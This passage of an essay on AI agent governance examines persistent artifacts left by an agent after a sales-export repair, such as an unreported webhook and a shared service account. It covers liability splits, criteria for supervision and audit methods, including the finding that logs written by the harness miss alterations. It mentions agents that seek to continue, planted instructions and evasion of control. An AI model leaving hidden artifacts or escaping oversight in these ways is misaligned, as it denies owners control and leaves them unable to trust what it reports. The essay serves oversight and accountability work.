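Penalising the agent would make little sense. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are software, and recommend controlling them through technical limits and training instead of the incentives and penalties used for human agents. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies.

In the sales export, the employee is the user, the firm is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. A reasonable division might be:

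| Origin | Who mainly answers | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Sought to continue | The developer, which trained the model | The firm ignored earlier warnings |
| Means to the task | The firm, if it pressed the agent to finish at any cost | The agent ignored a clear limit, which points to the developer |
| Forgotten | The firm, which didn't check what remained | The developer had promised automatic cleanup |
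| Product default | The product's maker | The firm knew about the feature and left it on |
| Planted text | The outsider | The firm or developer had skipped an established protection |

The employee would rarely be held responsible for an unreported webhook, unless they had asked for it or used the agent against the firm's rules. Developers have more influence over an agent's tendencies than the employee does, as the training experiment with the help-desk assistant shows. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's goal-directed behaviour as evidence about the state of mind of its developer and deployer. *Towards Responsible AI* proposes holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the agents cause it negligently or accidentally.

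Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing accident law needs refinement for AI agents, not an overhaul. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for large general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

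Negligence could be hard to prove for what an agent leaves behind. According to an essay in Noema, which argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, claimants currently have to show that the developer neglected a well-established precaution. There is hardly any established way to clean up after agents yet, so a claim over a forgotten webhook might fail. Inventories and default expiry dates could eventually become expected precautions, which would make such claims easier to prove.

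*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a possible split of duties for illegal conduct. The developer would have to ensure that the agent follows the law, the deployer would be strictly liable if it doesn't, and the user would have to avoid illegal agents. A similar split could work for what agents leave behind if strict liability covered only the cleanup. The firm would have to get the webhook removed whatever its origin, and whoever was at fault would pay for any damage. If an outsider had planted the instruction, the firm could try to recover its costs from them, but it would have to get the webhook removed without waiting for them to be identified.

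## How do the criteria judge the same artifacts?

The webhook (d) fails all four criteria, so any of them would justify removing it. The criteria give different results for the other four artifacts in the sales export.

The verdicts below assume that the task was to repair the export and ended with the last transfer. They also assume that the employee who asked for the repair is responsible for the export, and that nobody has formally accepted anything the agent built. An artifact passes a criterion if it counts as supervised under that criterion.

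| Artifact | Task completion | Awareness | Revocability | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nightly job | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| (b) Retry process | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| (c) Service account and key | Fails | Fails | Passes | Key passes, account fails |
| (d) Webhook | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| (e) Memory note | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All five artifacts fail the task completion criterion because they outlast the repair, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The results also depend on how the employee worded the request.

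The nightly job meets half of the criteria. The employee knows about it and can have it deleted, but it keeps running after the repair is done and has no end date. A proper handover would fix both failures.

The retry process and the memory note pass only on revocability, which is of little use while nobody responsible knows they exist. The service account also passes on revocability, with the same limitation, and its key passes on expiry. But after the key expires, anyone who can issue a new one could make the account usable again.

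The number of criteria an artifact fails does not measure how dangerous it is. The nightly job and the key each fail two, but the job produces a file the employee wants, while anyone who finds the key can access the sales figures.

### Three ways to combine the criteria

Under an any-failure rule, an artifact is in breach if it fails even one criterion. All five artifacts fail at least one, including the nightly job, which is acceptable by almost any standard. In this example, the rule gives the same result as deleting all five without checking any of them.

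*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test of this kind of rule on a related fault, agents having more access than their task needs. The test covered 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. One method flagged any configuration that broke at least one of five rules based on security guidance. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. On two of the sources, the method did slightly worse than flagging everything.

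Flagging every configuration scores well when bad ones are common. If a share *p* of them is bad, the score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This baseline's scores ranged from 0.154 to 0.763 across sources, which implies that the share of configurations with too much access ranged from about 8% to about 62%. A strict rule can score well for the same reason, so its score needs to be compared with the baseline. Zhao adds that none of these scores show how the rules would do in a new deployment.

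An any-failure rule can also miss danger because it judges each artifact separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of two purchasing agents that each stay within their own limit but together buy two items when the principal wanted one. Suppose each purchase comes from a scheduled job with an open task, a known owner, a working off switch and an end date. Every job passes all four criteria, even if there are a thousand such jobs and each could order an item. None of the criteria requires a shared limit, which would prevent the extra purchases because once one agent reserved the purchase, the others couldn't make it.

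An all-failures rule counts an artifact as a breach only if it fails every criterion. In the sales export, it catches only the webhook. It misses the service account because an administrator who has never heard of the account could still disable it. Yet it would catch a harmless subscription to the supplier's newsletter if the agent had signed up through its own account and the emails went to a mailbox that nobody reads. The rule is also easy to evade. If the supplier let the agent give the webhook an end date ten years away, the webhook would pass on expiry and no longer count as a breach.

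A layered rule asks more of an artifact the closer it is to acting:

- **Inert data:** a responsible person can delete or disable it.
- **Dormant trigger:** that person also knows about it.
- **Running process:** it also has an end date and serves a task that is still open.

This comes closer to common sense about the triggers, since the nightly job passes and the webhook doesn't. But it also flags a website that the firm ordered and accepted, because the agent finished building the site long ago and nobody wants it to have an end date. It misses the key, which counts as inert data, and flags the retry process, which is probably the least serious of the five.

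The layers could instead be based on each artifact's possible consequences. Kochar and colleagues suggest this for a different purpose, deciding which actions an agent may take alone. Users can sort actions by how sensitive the data is, how much is at stake and whether anyone can reverse the result. If the user hasn't chosen, the agent has to ask. In their travel prototype, the agent asks by default before buying a non-refundable ticket or sending passport details to an airline. The key would then have to meet stricter requirements than the retry process. The drawback is that someone has to judge what each artifact could do, which is harder than checking whether it is running.

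### When a thousand sessions share one account

So far each artifact has belonged to one agent with one task. If the firm runs a thousand sessions of the repair agent at once, all reading the same memory notes and logging in through the same service account, when is the task over?

How the criteria judge an artifact depends partly on what "the agent" means. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the running instance and the authority a principal has delegated. Delegated authority lasts as long as its grant, so it can outlast a short-lived instance. One configured agent may run as thousands of instances at once.

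Treating a task as over when its session ends works for anything that only that session uses. Claude Code's agent teams, in which one session directs several others, already work partly this way. According to *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), the helpers' processes end with the session, and newer versions also delete the team's configuration, but the task list stays on the computer so that a resumed session can continue. If the same rule applied to the shared account, the first session to finish would delete the account, and 999 others would lose access.

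Treating the task as over only when the principal ceases to exist has the opposite fault. The principal is the firm, which may exist for decades, so the account could remain that long. The principal is more useful for deciding who is responsible for the account. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a human principal, and "thick" identity for telling AI agents apart by their goals. They point out that if all copies of a model shared one set of goals, ending a single conversation wouldn't shut the agent down. They also note that California's SB 53 doesn't explain how to attribute an evasion of control when a system runs as millions of copies. A cleanup rule can mostly avoid that problem because it needs a person to remove the account, not a count of the agents that used it.

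That leaves the deployment, which is the best unit for shared artifacts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines a deployment by its model and version, harness settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and time in force. This definition gives the shared account an owner and a time period. It also fits Casheekar and Tangirala's advice that evaluators treat a persistent assistant's continuing stream of work as one unit instead of counting its sessions separately.

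By that definition, a new model version counts as a new deployment, so the firm would have to decide about the account again at each upgrade. That may be a nuisance, but an upgrade is a natural time to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations re-verify agents' credentials when the underlying model changes. It also recommends a clear policy on whether credentials expire, transfer or need new authorisation when agents continue past the session that authorised them.

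So the task should end per session for private artifacts and per deployment for shared ones, with the principal answerable for both.

### One session finishes while another continues

Suppose one session creates the service account to repair the sales export and finishes on Tuesday. Another session is using the same service account to reconcile invoices for the accounts department and needs it until Friday.

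If the firm deletes the account on Tuesday, the invoice work fails. If it changes nothing, permission given for a repair is still being used for a different purpose after the repair is over. Zhu and Wang call this laundering the ended authority through whatever the two tasks share. *The Agent Operating System (AOS) (2026)*, a proposed design for running many agents, requires only that revocation stop new delegated work and define how to handle work already under way, so the firm still has to choose between these two outcomes.

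Zhu and Wang's method is to record the smallest sets of permissions that would be enough for each piece of work. Call the permission for the repair *R* and the permission for the invoices *I*. There are three possibilities on Tuesday:

- Only {*R*} is enough. The invoice session could log in only because of the repair, so it has to stop or get its own approval.
- Either {*R*} or {*I*} is enough. The session may continue once the system has switched it to *I*.
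- Only {*R*, *I*} together is enough. The session has to stop, because half of its permission has ended.

The switch must leave the remaining operation unchanged, so the session can't use the occasion to do more. Each job the session started needs its own switch, unless the session's switch explicitly covers it.

The deployment needs an end date that only its owner can extend. The simpler rule of keeping the account until its last user has finished could keep it indefinitely. If a new session starts every ten minutes and each lasts half an hour, about three are always running.

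Shared memory is harder to divide than an account. By Tuesday, hundreds of sessions may have read the note about the service account and acted on it, so deleting the note then would protect only sessions that hadn't yet read it. Lu warns that when other agents have already used saved information to start further work, the controller may have to stop that work too.

### What could an inspector check?

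A statement such as "our agents leave nothing behind" is hard for an inspector to check. Zhao argues that anyone making a claim about an agent should fix four things before looking at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm could claim, for example, that every schedule, key and webhook its repair agent created in March had a named owner and an end date within a day. The records would be the inventory, the crontabs, the login service's list of keys and the supplier's list of webhooks.

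One webhook without an owner would contradict the claim, provided the inventory that should name the owner is complete for March. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the records must cover everything the agent created. If the supplier won't share its list and the inspector finds no breach elsewhere, the claim is undecidable. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records and hasn't tested it on real ones.

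An inspector has four main ways to look for breaches:

| Method | What it can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | Whether an artifact has an end date, and who may delete it | What the artifact has done |
| Read the logs | Whether something ran after the task ended | Events that nobody recorded |
| Test a shutdown | Whether the off switch works | Artifacts on systems outside the test |
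| Try a sample of expired artifacts | Whether end dates take effect | Artifacts missing from the list |

Logs are less dependable than they look. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the run's record. Readers of such records could identify what went wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. The harness log proposed earlier for the inventory has the same weakness.

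Signing the log doesn't solve this. A hash chain exposes changes made to a log after it is written, but in a test that Zhao cites, it flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications. A separate log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The inspector therefore needs a record from someone else, such as the login service or the supplier.

Even an independent record may not identify the session responsible. In one of Zhao's examples, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log records only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, the entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. If a thousand sessions shared the account, there would be many more possible senders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using identifiers to distinguish otherwise identical instances, and having the organisation assign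 accountability to owners or roles in advance. Ding and colleagues found almost no research on auditing which credential permitted which effect, so an inspector would have few established methods to use.

A test shutdown is more direct. Lu would keep the checking criteria and records where neither the agents nor the shutdown software can reach them, and would repeat the check whenever the relevant configuration changes. For a shared account, the test should also confirm that sessions with their own permission keep working.

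Sampling suits a firm with thousands of expired keys. Finding one key that still works disproves the claim that all of them have stopped working, but finding none in the sample is weaker evidence that the claim is true. If an inspector tries 60 keys chosen at random and all fail, as many as 5% of the expired keys could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 0.05)^60 is about 0.05.

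None of these methods can establish whether the owner knows what is still running. An approval in a log shows only that somebody used an account to click a button, not what they understood. The inspector would have to interview the owner, preferably asking what the agent left running before showing them the inventory.

How hard the inspector's job is then depends on the combined rule. Under the any-failure rule, a single crontab line with no end date proves a breach, but clearing the firm means checking all four criteria for every artifact, including what people know. Under the all-failures rule, the firm can clear an artifact by pointing to an end date, but to prove a breach the inspector has to show that the owner didn't know about the artifact, which the owner has reason to deny. Under the layered rule, the inspector must first establish each artifact's grade, which for the memory note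 means examining the settings of every harness that might load it.
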